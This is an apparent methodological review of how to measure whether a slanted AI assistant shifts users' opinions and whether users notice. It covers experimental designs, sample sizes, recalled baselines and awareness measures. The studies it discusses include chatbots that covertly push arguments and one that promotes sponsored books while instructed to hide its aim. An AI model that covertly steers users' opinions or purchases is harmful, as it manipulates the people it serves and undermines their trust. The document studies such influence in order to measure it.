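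Hypothetical questions are probably even harder to answer about an assistant. A voter can set aside one accusation, but a writer has to guess which arguments she would have thought of without it. In the first trolley experiment, people's hypothetical judgements tended to agree with advice the researchers had chosen at random. The counterfactual format therefore measures what people believe about an influence, so researchers still need an experiment to measure the influence itself.

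People misreport change even when only minutes have passed. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, asked Americans the same policy questions twice in a short survey, then asked whether their support had changed. When an answer had changed, people reported the right direction 39% of the time, said their view had stayed about the same 50% of the time, and reported the wrong direction 11% of the time. When it hadn't, they reported a change 19% of the time. Some of the mismatched reports may be right, since a person can hesitate between two answers without changing her mind, or change it too little to choose a different answer.

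### Two designs that avoid the problem

The simplest solution is to randomly assign people to an opinionated assistant or a control condition, then ask for their views once, afterwards. The difference between the group averages estimates the assistant's average effect on the people assigned to it. Jakesch and colleagues used this design, and delayed the main question after the writing task so that people would be less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

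This design needs only one survey and no memory of earlier views, but it needs many participants because people's opinions differ widely for reasons unrelated to the assistant. For two equal groups with N people in total, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 2/√N standard deviations (SD). With 400 people that is 0.1 SD, so the experiment would miss a true effect of 0.2 SD about half the time.

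Recording a baseline in addition to using a control group gives a more precise estimate of the same average effect, because it accounts for much of the difference between people. If the correlation between baseline and final answers is r, adjusting for the baseline with regression multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.8 cuts the standard error by 40%, the same improvement as having 2.8 times as many participants. Regression generally works better than subtracting the baseline from the final answer. At a correlation of 0.5, subtraction does not reduce the standard error, while regression reduces it by 13%.

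In the eight-week field experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect of covert arguments with a standard error of 0.018 SD. Comparing the same 2,566 people without any earlier information about them would have given a standard error of about 0.04 SD. With the baselines, the researchers could also have the chatbot argue against each person's own position and check whether supporters and opponents responded differently.

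The main drawbacks of a baseline are an extra survey, a longer study and dropout between surveys. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* notes that the gain in precision assumes the design does not shrink the sample. With a correlation of 0.8, a study could lose almost two-thirds of its participants before the gain disappeared. But dropout after random assignment can also bias the result. If some users leave because the slant annoys them, those who remain may be easier to persuade than the control group. Velez and colleagues found no sign of this, since 81% of each group completed the final survey.

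Researchers could also have each person use both assistants, half in one order and half in the other. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, generally endorse such designs, but show that the average over both periods is biased if the first condition has lasting effects that differ between the two orders. Suppose the opinionated assistant shifts views by 0.5 points, and 0.3 points remain after its users switch to a neutral one. People who start with the neutral assistant carry nothing over. Comparing the two groups gives the correct effect of 0.5 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second, so the average is 0.35.

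Researchers often test for such carry-over before combining the periods, but the test can easily miss it. When Liu and Zhang added an artificial carry-over effect of 0.20 points to real data, the test did not detect it. The design is therefore a poor choice for studying opinion shifts, which researchers expect to last for at least some time.

### Whether a baseline question makes people stick to their answer

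Recording a baseline could change the result. Someone who has just said she opposes fracking may want to appear consistent when the question comes up again. The first question could also draw her attention to the issue or reveal what the study is about.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without repeated questions in six studies and found that repeating questions tended to give the same results with much greater precision. In a larger test with 13,163 people, Jordan and colleagues then repeated six political experiments in three samples and randomly varied whether people answered an earlier question. Effects were about 20% smaller on average among those who did, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 29%.

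Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking the earlier question in most cases, because it typically halved the standard error. The reduction was 41% in experiments where each person saw only one version of the material, which most resemble a study of an assistant. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.20 SD and about 400 people, adding the baseline question raised the chance of detecting the effect from 52% to 89%. It also made the estimates more accurate on average, even though it shrank the effect by a fifth. With about 1,600 people, the designs with and without a baseline were almost equally accurate.

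It is unclear why the effects shrank. They shrank by 54% among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed and by 2% among the rest, which could mean that people who remember their first answer try to stick to it. But the researchers warn that this comparison may be misleading. The experimental material made people more likely to change their answers, and those who changed were more likely to misreport it, so sorting people by accuracy partly undoes the random assignment.

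A common precaution is to record the baseline weeks earlier, among questions on unrelated subjects. The second autocomplete experiment used such a delay, and Velez and colleagues placed their questions about basic income among questions on other policies. Jordan and colleagues found that moving the two questions further apart within a survey did not reduce the problem. However, their surveys took most people five to ten minutes, and they did not test delays of weeks.

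A long delay will probably still help, because people who can't remember an answer can't deliberately repeat it. When the students in the spanking experiments tried to recall a rating they had given seven to eleven weeks earlier, those whose belief the text had contradicted were off by about 1.3 points on average. However, stating an opinion might make it firmer, even if the person later forgets stating it. Researchers could check for this by leaving out the baseline question for a random part of the sample and seeing whether the assistant's effect is larger there.

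### When a recalled baseline is the fairer comparison

Some researchers who evaluate training courses prefer recalled baselines. In the late 1970s, the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues argued that a course can change how people use a rating scale, which they called response shift. Suppose a manager rates her interviewing skills at 4 out of 5. A course improves them but also shows her how much she had been missing. By her stricter standard she again rates herself 4, so the recorded ratings show no improvement. If she now rates her earlier skills at 2, that recalled baseline is more informative than the recorded 4, because she used the same standard to rate her current skills. In some of Howard's studies, improvements calculated from recalled baselines agreed better with outside judges' ratings than those calculated from recorded ones.

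Opinion ratings can have the same problem when people's understanding of a question changes. Someone might support "universal basic income" because she thinks it means payments to the poor. After an assistant explains that the rich would receive it too, her rating falls from 4 to 2, although her view of what the government should do may not have changed. A control group doesn't solve this, because only the assistant's users have learned the new meaning. People's understanding of the ends of a scale can change too. A person who reads very radical proposals may decide that "strongly support" no longer describes her position.

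Response shift is a less convincing explanation when the question is concrete, such as whether to vote for a particular law. A change in standards also doesn't make it correct to misreport a specific past answer. The students in the spanking experiments, for example, had to circle their earlier answer, though some may have rated their old belief afresh instead.

Recalled baselines are also weak for studying opinions because nobody can independently assess how strongly a manager used to support a policy, whereas outside judges can assess whether she has become a better interviewer. If she remembers her old view as further from her present one than what she recorded at the time, she may be applying a new standard, or she may expect to have changed.

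Researchers can test for response shift in several ways:

- They can define key terms in every survey and pair general questions with concrete ones. Velez and colleagues, for example, asked whether the government should provide a basic income and also whether it should pay all adults about $1,500 a month. If only answers to the general question move, people may have changed how they interpret it.
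- They can ask everyone to rate a fictional person's position, such as that of a woman who would allow fracking only far from homes. If the assistant's users place her at a different point on the scale from the control group, they are probably using the scale differently.
- They can ask a random half of participants which answer they gave before, and the other half how they would now rate the view they held then. A large difference between the two would suggest that people have changed their standard as well as forgotten their answer.

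### Later surveys and measures of behaviour

A second survey some weeks later helps separate a lasting change of mind from a wish to match an essay, but it needs more people if the effect fades. In the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD, and detecting the smaller effect equally reliably takes nearly three times as many people. The team also planned a second survey four weeks after the main experiment, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

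The later survey should look unrelated to the assistant, so that people have less reason to please the researchers or stay consistent with what they wrote. It could cover many policies and come from a separate survey team. Participants should agree to several surveys at the start, and the researchers should explain the connection at the end.

Behaviour can show whether a shift extends beyond questionnaire answers. Researchers could offer participants the chance to sign a petition or divide a small sum between campaigns. Similarly, people in the e-book experiment could exchange their chosen book for a dollar. Such choices do not depend on how someone interprets a rating scale, and faking them means giving something up. But people also choose for other reasons. If participants can keep the money, for example, someone who needs it may do so whatever she thinks of the campaigns.

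Small shifts are also harder to detect with yes-or-no outcomes. In the field experiment, the covert arguments' effect on the three-question opinion scale was almost twice its standard error, but their effect on the imaginary vote was smaller than its standard error, so the experiment could not show whether votes had shifted.

### Why one user's shift remains uncertain

These designs estimate average effects, so they cannot show what a particular user would have thought without the assistant. Graham and Coppock point out that people can sometimes be confident about what would otherwise have happened. For example, we know that a skydiver who survived a jump with a parachute would have died without it. We have no comparable knowledge of what a particular woman would otherwise have thought about fracking.

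A recorded baseline shows that a user's answer changed, but answers also change without an assistant. If answers to two surveys have a correlation of 0.8, individual changes have a standard deviation about 0.63 times that of the answers themselves (0.63 SD), even if nothing has influenced anyone. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 21% of people would move at least 0.5 SD towards the assistant's side without its influence. An assistant that shifted everyone by 0.2 SD would raise that share to about 32%. So about two-thirds of the users who moved that far would have done so anyway, and researchers could not tell from the data which ones.

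Measuring each person's opinion more times beforehand would make their starting point more certain, but it can't rule out that a news story or a conversation with a friend caused a later shift. Switching one user repeatedly between a slanted and a neutral assistant would not isolate the assistant's effect either, because the slanted assistant's arguments could still affect her during the neutral periods.

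### A design for a month of use

Researchers could test whether a month with an assistant that opposes fracking changes its users' views by comparing them with users of an otherwise identical assistant that gives a balanced account. The difference between the two groups' views would show the effect of the slant, but not the effect of using an assistant rather than none.

| Time | What participants do | What researchers do |
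|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Use an ordinary assistant | Record views on fracking three times, among questions on other policies |
| End of week 4 | Continue as before | Randomly assign people to the slanted or balanced version |
| Weeks 5 to 8 | Use the assigned version for their own purposes and one set task a week | Record how often fracking comes up and what the assistant says about it |
| Week 9 | Complete a survey on many policies | Measure current views, then ask for recalled baselines at the end |
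| Week 13 | Complete a second survey and divide $5 between two campaigns | Measure whether the shift has lasted and affects behaviour |

Participants would spend the first month getting used to the assistant, as in the field experiment. The researchers would sort them into small blocks with similar opinions and habits, then randomise within each block. Velez and colleagues used blocks of 20, matched on opinion, use of the service, completion of earlier tasks and trust. The researchers would not ask about fracking during weeks 5 to 8, because repeated questions might make people more alert to the slant.

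Some of the weekly tasks should involve energy policy, such as drafting a letter about local electricity prices. Otherwise many users might never mention fracking, just as 40% of the treated group in the field experiment never saw basic income mentioned. If the slant shifts opinion by 0.2 SD among people who encounter it, but only half the participants do, the average effect is 0.1 SD and the study needs four times as many people. Assigning these tasks avoids this problem, but the result then applies to people who use the assistant for work on the issue, which ordinary users may rarely do.

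Two equal groups need a total of about 31.4 × (1 − r²) / d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level. Every row of the table uses this formula except the last, which is scaled up from the precision of the field experiment. That experiment had up to six baselines per person and other background measures. The figures in brackets are the number of people to assign if 81% complete the final survey.

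| Information about earlier views | To detect 0.2 SD | To detect 0.03 SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 790 (970) | 35,000 (43,000) |
| One baseline, correlation of 0.8 | 280 (350) | 12,600 (15,500) |
| As precise as the field experiment | 160 (200) | 7,200 (8,900) |

If the baseline questions shrink the effect by 20%, the last two rows need about 56% more people. Assigning about 550 people would therefore be sensible for an effect of 0.2 SD, which allows for that reduction and for a single good baseline. A study of this size could detect a shift like those in the first autocomplete experiment, but finding nothing would not rule out a shift of 0.03 SD, about the size of the one in the field experiment.

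Detecting a shift of 0.03 SD would require a much larger study. Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million registered voters to recruit 3,160 participants, so recruiting 8,900 at the same rate would take about 14 million invitations. At $4 a week for eight weeks and $10 for each of the two final surveys, which is close to what that experiment paid, participant payments would total about $29,000 for 550 people and $460,000 for 8,900, not including the cost of building and running the assistant.

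## Measuring whether people were aware of the influence

A small minority of users can account for an average shift in opinion, so most of those who deny that an assistant influenced them may be right. Researchers need to know at least how many people changed their opinions before calling these denials mistaken.

### How many people must have moved

In the first autocomplete experiment, 35% of the control group called social media good for society, compared with 45% of the people whose assistant favoured it, so the assistant changed the answers of at least 10 in every 100 users. If it changed exactly 10, the other 90 could all truthfully deny its influence. Between 20% and 34% of users, depending on their own view, told Jakesch and colleagues that the assistant had influenced them, which is a large enough share to include the 10% whose answers must have changed.

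The true number of users whose answer changed could be much higher. At the extreme, all 45 favourable users would have answered differently without the assistant, and all 35 who would have been favourable without it moved away. That would make 80 in 100 who changed their answer. This is far-fetched, but people do move in both directions, and each person who moves away from the AI's position offsets one who moves towards it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, participants moved against the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misunderstood which side it took.

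The figure of 10 in 100 counts only people who switch between a favourable answer and any other. For an average rating, the minimum share of people who changed their opinion is the average shift divided by the largest possible shift. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved opinions by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Nobody can move more than four points, so at least 12% of people must have changed their opinion. Treating one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote gives a minimum of 21%. For the covert arguments, the same treatment gives a minimum of 1%, but the confidence interval includes zero, so possibly nobody changed their opinion.

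Sometimes the minimum is high enough to prove that some people were influenced without reporting it. If at least 30% of a group moved and 80% report nothing, the two shares add up to 110%, so at least 10% must belong to both. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues passes this test. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 26.8% when an otherwise identical chatbot merely listed those books first. The promotion therefore changed the choices of at least 34.4% of users. Since 77.7% reported no bias, at least 12% chose a sponsored book because of the promotion and reported no bias. (Sampling error makes this figure uncertain by seven or eight points either way.)

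In another version, the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. It changed the choices of at least 13.8% of users, and 85.4% reported no bias. These shares total less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap. The figures therefore don't prove that anyone was steered without reporting it, although that seems most likely in this version. The shares in the first trolley experiment also total less than 100%, with at least 19% of judgements changed and 80% of participants denying any change, so Krügel and colleagues needed to compare participants' hypothetical answers.

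### Comparing hypothetical answers

Because users are randomly assigned to groups, comparing their hypothetical answers tests whether they can recognise the assistant's influence and set it aside. If they could, these answers would not differ between groups. Any remaining difference is influence they have mistaken for their own opinion.

Suppose 2,000 people write about a ban on fracking, half with an assistant that favours the ban and half with one that opposes it. Afterwards, they say whether they support the ban and whether they would have given the same answer without the assistant. The numbers in this table are invented.

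| Out of 1,000 users of each assistant | Assistant favours the ban | Assistant opposes the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Support the ban now | 500 | 400 |
| Support it now, but say they would have opposed it | 40 | 10 |
| Oppose it now, but say they would have supported it | 10 | 30 |
| Would have supported it, by their own account | 470 | 420 |

The groups' current answers differ by 10 percentage points and their hypothetical answers by 5, so users recognised and removed half of the assistants' combined effect. The share who said their answer would have been the same, 95.5%, does not show this. Without an assistant, the two groups would have had about the same number of supporters, so at least 50 of the 2,000 hypothetical answers must be wrong.

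The comparison needs a large sample. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. With 200 in each, zero would fall well within the interval, and a careless reader might mistake that for proof that people recognized the influence. Even a precise estimate of zero would describe only the average, because the errors can cancel out if as many users imagine an influence as wrongly deny one. Users who are suspicious of AI might also overcorrect for its influence, and their hypothetical answers would then lean away from their assistant's side.

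People may also repeat their current answer for reasons other than a lack of self-knowledge. Someone who has just said she supports the ban may not want to look easily led. To check for this, researchers could ask a random half of users for the hypothetical answer without first asking for their current one. If the hypothetical answers differ less between the assistants' users in that half, a wish for consistency probably explains part of the difference in the other half.

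Other users may now hold their view for good reasons. A woman who has read a convincing argument about groundwater may think she would have come across it anyway, or that any sensible person would reach the same conclusion. She is then judging the argument rather than reconstructing what she would have thought without it. Her answer still counts as a failure to remove the influence, even if her opinion is sound.

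Some users don't know what they would have said without the assistant, so their current view is a reasonable guess. Researchers could instead ask them for the chance, from 0% to 100%, that their answer would have been different. If the assistant must have changed at least 10% of users' answers and the average reply is 3%, the group has underestimated its influence, even if each person was honestly uncertain.

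### What makes a good question about awareness

Newell and Shanks proposed four criteria for measuring awareness. They call a measure reliable if it isn't affected by things that leave the behaviour unchanged, such as a wish to make a good impression. It is relevant if it concerns the information people actually used. It is immediate if people answer during the task or as soon as possible afterwards, before they forget. It is sensitive if people answer under conditions that make remembering as easy as possible, for example with the original material in front of them.

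The questions that Jakesch and colleagues asked are typical of the field, and none of them meets all four criteria.

| Question | Reliable | Relevant | Immediate | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the suggestions "reasonable and balanced"? | Doubtful, because people who like the tool may agree out of goodwill | Partly, because a suggestion can be reasonable without the whole set being balanced | Fairly, because it came minutes after writing, but after the opinion questions | Poor, because users had to remember the suggestions |
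| Did the assistant inspire or change "my thinking and argument"? | Doubtful, because admitting influence can be embarrassing | Partly, because it combines inspiration with change, and the essay with the opinion | Fairly, for the same reason | Poor, because it asks for a summary of the whole session |
| What was the study about? | Doubtful, because experienced participants guess better | Poor, because it concerns the researchers' aims | Fairly, if it comes straight after the task | Poor, because it offers no reminders |

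The second question may explain why users who already agreed with the assistant reported more influence than those who disagreed, because an assistant can inspire an argument for a view its user already holds. None of the three questions was about whether the user's opinion had changed.

Relevance is the hardest criterion to apply to assistants. Newell and Shanks describe a woman whose mother once told her that spinach is rich in iron. She now believes spinach is healthy and orders it in a restaurant. She may have forgotten her mother's advice, but she knows the belief that led to her order, so they say it would be wrong to call the decision unconsciously influenced. By the same standard, a writer who says that the risk of wrongful executions changed her mind is aware of her reason, even if she has forgotten that an assistant suggested it.

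That is a good argument against calling her shift unconscious. Researchers still need to ask about the earlier cause to learn whether people credit the assistant, but the answer is a poor test of whether people know their own reasons. Sher and Winkielman (2014) object more generally that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influence. They argue that the mind's structure makes it likely that people's reports about their thinking sometimes won't match their actual thinking.

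Researchers can test how well a question detects awareness by asking it of people who had certainly been told about the influence. In one version of the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled each of those "Sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the percentage of the products they named that were really sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The average score was only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have counted labelled promotion as bias. Some of the people who reported no bias in the unlabelled version may also have noticed the promotion, so the minimum of 12% applies to people who didn't report it, and the number who didn't notice it could be smaller.

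Asking people to name the products was still useful because it separates detection from vague suspicion. When the chatbot actively promoted sponsored products, 80% of the products named by people who reported bias were sponsored. Among suspicious users of the search engine, only 24% were, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 150 people in five groups that tested defences against manipulative chatbots. One defence, delivered just as it was needed, made people comply less often but did not measurably increase their self-reported awareness of the manipulation. People may have resisted the influence without recognising it, or the experiment may have missed a moderate increase in awareness because each group had only about 30 people.

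The psychologist David Shanks describes a similar problem in laboratory studies of learning. A review pooled 67 experiments that had each found no statistically significant sign that participants were aware of what they had learned. Together, the experiments showed a small but clear degree of awareness (d = 0.16). A typical experiment among them had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small.

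### Selecting people who report no awareness

To show that an influence went unnoticed, researchers sometimes select the people who report no awareness of it and test whether it affected them. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) warns that measurement error alone can make this method appear to show unconscious influence. The selected group includes people who were unaware, but also people who were partly aware and reported otherwise because they misread the question, forgot or answered carelessly.

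Suppose that users rate their awareness of an assistant's influence from 1 (none) to 7 (complete), and that the average is 3. The rating has a statistical reliability of 0.5, which means that half the variation between people's ratings reflects real differences in awareness and half is random error. (This is a different meaning of "reliability" from Newell and Shanks's.) The researchers select the users with the lowest ratings, who average 1.5. Since only half of the gap between 1.5 and 3 is likely to be real, the group's expected true average is:

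3 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 3) = 2.25

A group that looks almost completely unaware includes people who were partly aware, and they could account for some or all of the group's shift in opinion. If the researchers asked the same group again, they should expect an average of about 2.25. If the measure's reliability were 0.9, they should expect 1.65, and selecting people by their first answers would distort the results much less.

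In the worst case Shanks considers, the awareness test is no better than a coin toss. It would label half of all participants unaware regardless of what they knew, and that half would show the same effect as everyone else.

Shanks also found the problem in real data. In an experiment he reanalysed, 40 people searched for a letter on a crowded screen and learned to find it faster in layouts that were repeated. Afterwards, they looked at the repeated layouts without the letter and said which quarter of the screen it belonged in. In the first half of this test, 14 people did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. But they had found the letter 116 milliseconds faster in repeated layouts than in new ones, so they seemed to have learned without knowing it. In the second half of the test, however, nine of them scored higher, two scored lower and three scored the same. Their average rose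 by eight percentage points, to above the level of guessing. The correlation between the two halves was only 0.37.

Shanks recommends using one measure to select the unaware group and an independent one to estimate how aware that group is. The two measures could be the odd and even questions of a single test. Researchers disagree about how much error post hoc selection causes. In *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021), Asael Sklar and two colleagues, whose evidence for unconscious arithmetic Shanks had criticised, used simulations to argue that he overestimates the error. A reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, disputes this, and Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer, in *Functional dissociations vs. post-hoc selection*, call such selection a sampling fallacy. The size of the error depends on the reliability of the awareness measure, which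 studies of AI assistants can estimate by giving participants the measure twice.

Error in an awareness question can also hide a real difference between people who notice a slant and people who don't. Suppose that 30% of users notice and do not shift at all, while the other 70% shift by 0.5 points. If everyone has a 20% chance of wrongly reporting whether they noticed, those who say they noticed have shifted by 0.18 points on average, and the rest by 0.45. The measured difference is then 0.27 points instead of 0.5. Such error could partly explain why people who noticed a partisan chatbot's bias appeared to shift about as much as people who did not.

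People who deny being influenced may have started with different views from the other participants, so a comparison between them and the whole control group is no longer randomized.

### Whether people can tell what persuades them

Researchers who can't run a full experiment often ask people how persuasive they found a message. Health campaign designers have long used such ratings to choose between advertisements. In 2007, James Dillard and two colleagues combined 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* and found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes, which they took as support for using the ratings. But in 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages and found that the message people rated as more persuasive was more effective in only 58% of pairs, which was not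 reliably better than chance.

Both results can be right, because one compares people and the other compares messages. Suppose three people rate the persuasiveness of advertisement A at 3, 5 and 7, and it shifts their opinions by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points respectively. Three others rate advertisement B at 2, 4 and 6, and shift by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 points. Across all six people, ratings and shifts correlate at 0.9. But B has a lower average rating and a larger average effect, so a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the less effective advertisement.

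A correlation across people between how persuasive they rate a message and their attitudes afterwards may not show that they can sense its effect on them. People who already agree with a message probably find it more convincing, and they would also have more favourable attitudes afterwards. Others may notice that they have changed their minds and infer that the message must have been persuasive. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* reports statistical analyses of two studies of frightening messages, with about 200 people each. The analyses favoured the idea that the ratings lead to persuasion, but the studies measured everything at one time, which makes it hard to establish what caused what.

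It is also unclear what people are rating. According to *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, the ratings combine judgements of a message's overall impact with judgements of its particular qualities, so a user might rate an assistant highly because it writes well.

Recent experiments with AI allow a few direct comparisons between how much people were persuaded and how persuasive they thought the AI was. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning about ChatGPT's bias reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and people's ratings of how persuasive it had been also fell (d = −0.31), in line with the actual change. However, the warning also reduced people's trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again, so they may have rated the chatbot lower because they liked it less.

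In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans judged four products they might buy for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, then read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, rating the product again after each. The researchers randomly varied which came first and whether each was positive or negative. On average, a summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction on a five-point scale. Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order.

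Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though a summary sometimes changed their ratings more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may underestimate how much they rely on AI summaries. This is plausible, but participants ranked helpfulness, and a source can be influential without being helpful. One alarming sentence in a summary might put someone off a camera, even if she learned much more from the reviews. The ranking was also right in one important respect, because people followed the reviews more than the summary when the two disagreed. It would have been fairer to ask participants which source had changed their rating more.

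### Measures for slant, shift and cause

Users may not notice that the assistant's answers were slanted, that their own opinion shifted, or that the assistant caused the shift. One general question about influence can't show which of these a user missed, so a study needs at least one measure for each.

| What users may miss | What researchers can ask | What they can compare the answers with |
|---|---|---|
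| The slant | How many of every ten suggestions favoured each side? | The record of what the assistant suggested, and answers from users of a balanced assistant |
| The shift | Which answer did you give in the first survey? | The recorded baseline, and the control group's memory errors |
| The cause | What would you have answered without the assistant? | Hypothetical answers from users of an assistant with the opposite slant |

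Researchers need comparison groups to judge whether people noticed the influence. Some users of a balanced assistant will call it slanted, so researchers should measure how many do before they treat the same answer from users of a slanted assistant as detection. People in the control group will also misremember their earlier answers, so only the additional error among users of the slanted assistant is evidence that they missed a shift.

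To test whether people can identify what changed their opinion, researchers could also show them a list of possible influences, including one that never happened, such as a news article nobody in the study saw. People sometimes blame things that had no effect, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did with the power saw. If 15% of users credit the made-up article and 20% credit the assistant, most of those who credit the assistant may just be inclined to say yes to whatever is on the list.

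The order of the questions matters because each can reveal what the next is about. Users should state their current opinion first, then give their hypothetical answer, then recall their baseline, and finally judge whether the suggestions were slanted. But people answer that last question best while they still remember the suggestions, and this order delays it. One solution is to randomly split users into thirds and ask each third a different awareness question right after the opinion question. Researchers would then have prompt answers to all three, though not from the same people.

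Researchers should tell another group about the slant before they start. If many of them still call the suggestions balanced, the question is a poor measure of awareness, and the same answer from other users is weak evidence that they were unaware. Researchers should also ask each question twice in different words, so that they can estimate its reliability and follow Shanks's advice if they analyze the least aware users separately.

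Researchers can check what each person says about the assistant's slant and their own earlier opinion against a record. They might find, for example, that 40% of users misjudged the slant, 25% misremembered which side they had been on, and 15% did both. No such record exists for what caused a person's opinion to change, so researchers can report only how much of the average effect users failed to recognise and the minimum number of users who must have been wrong about the cause.
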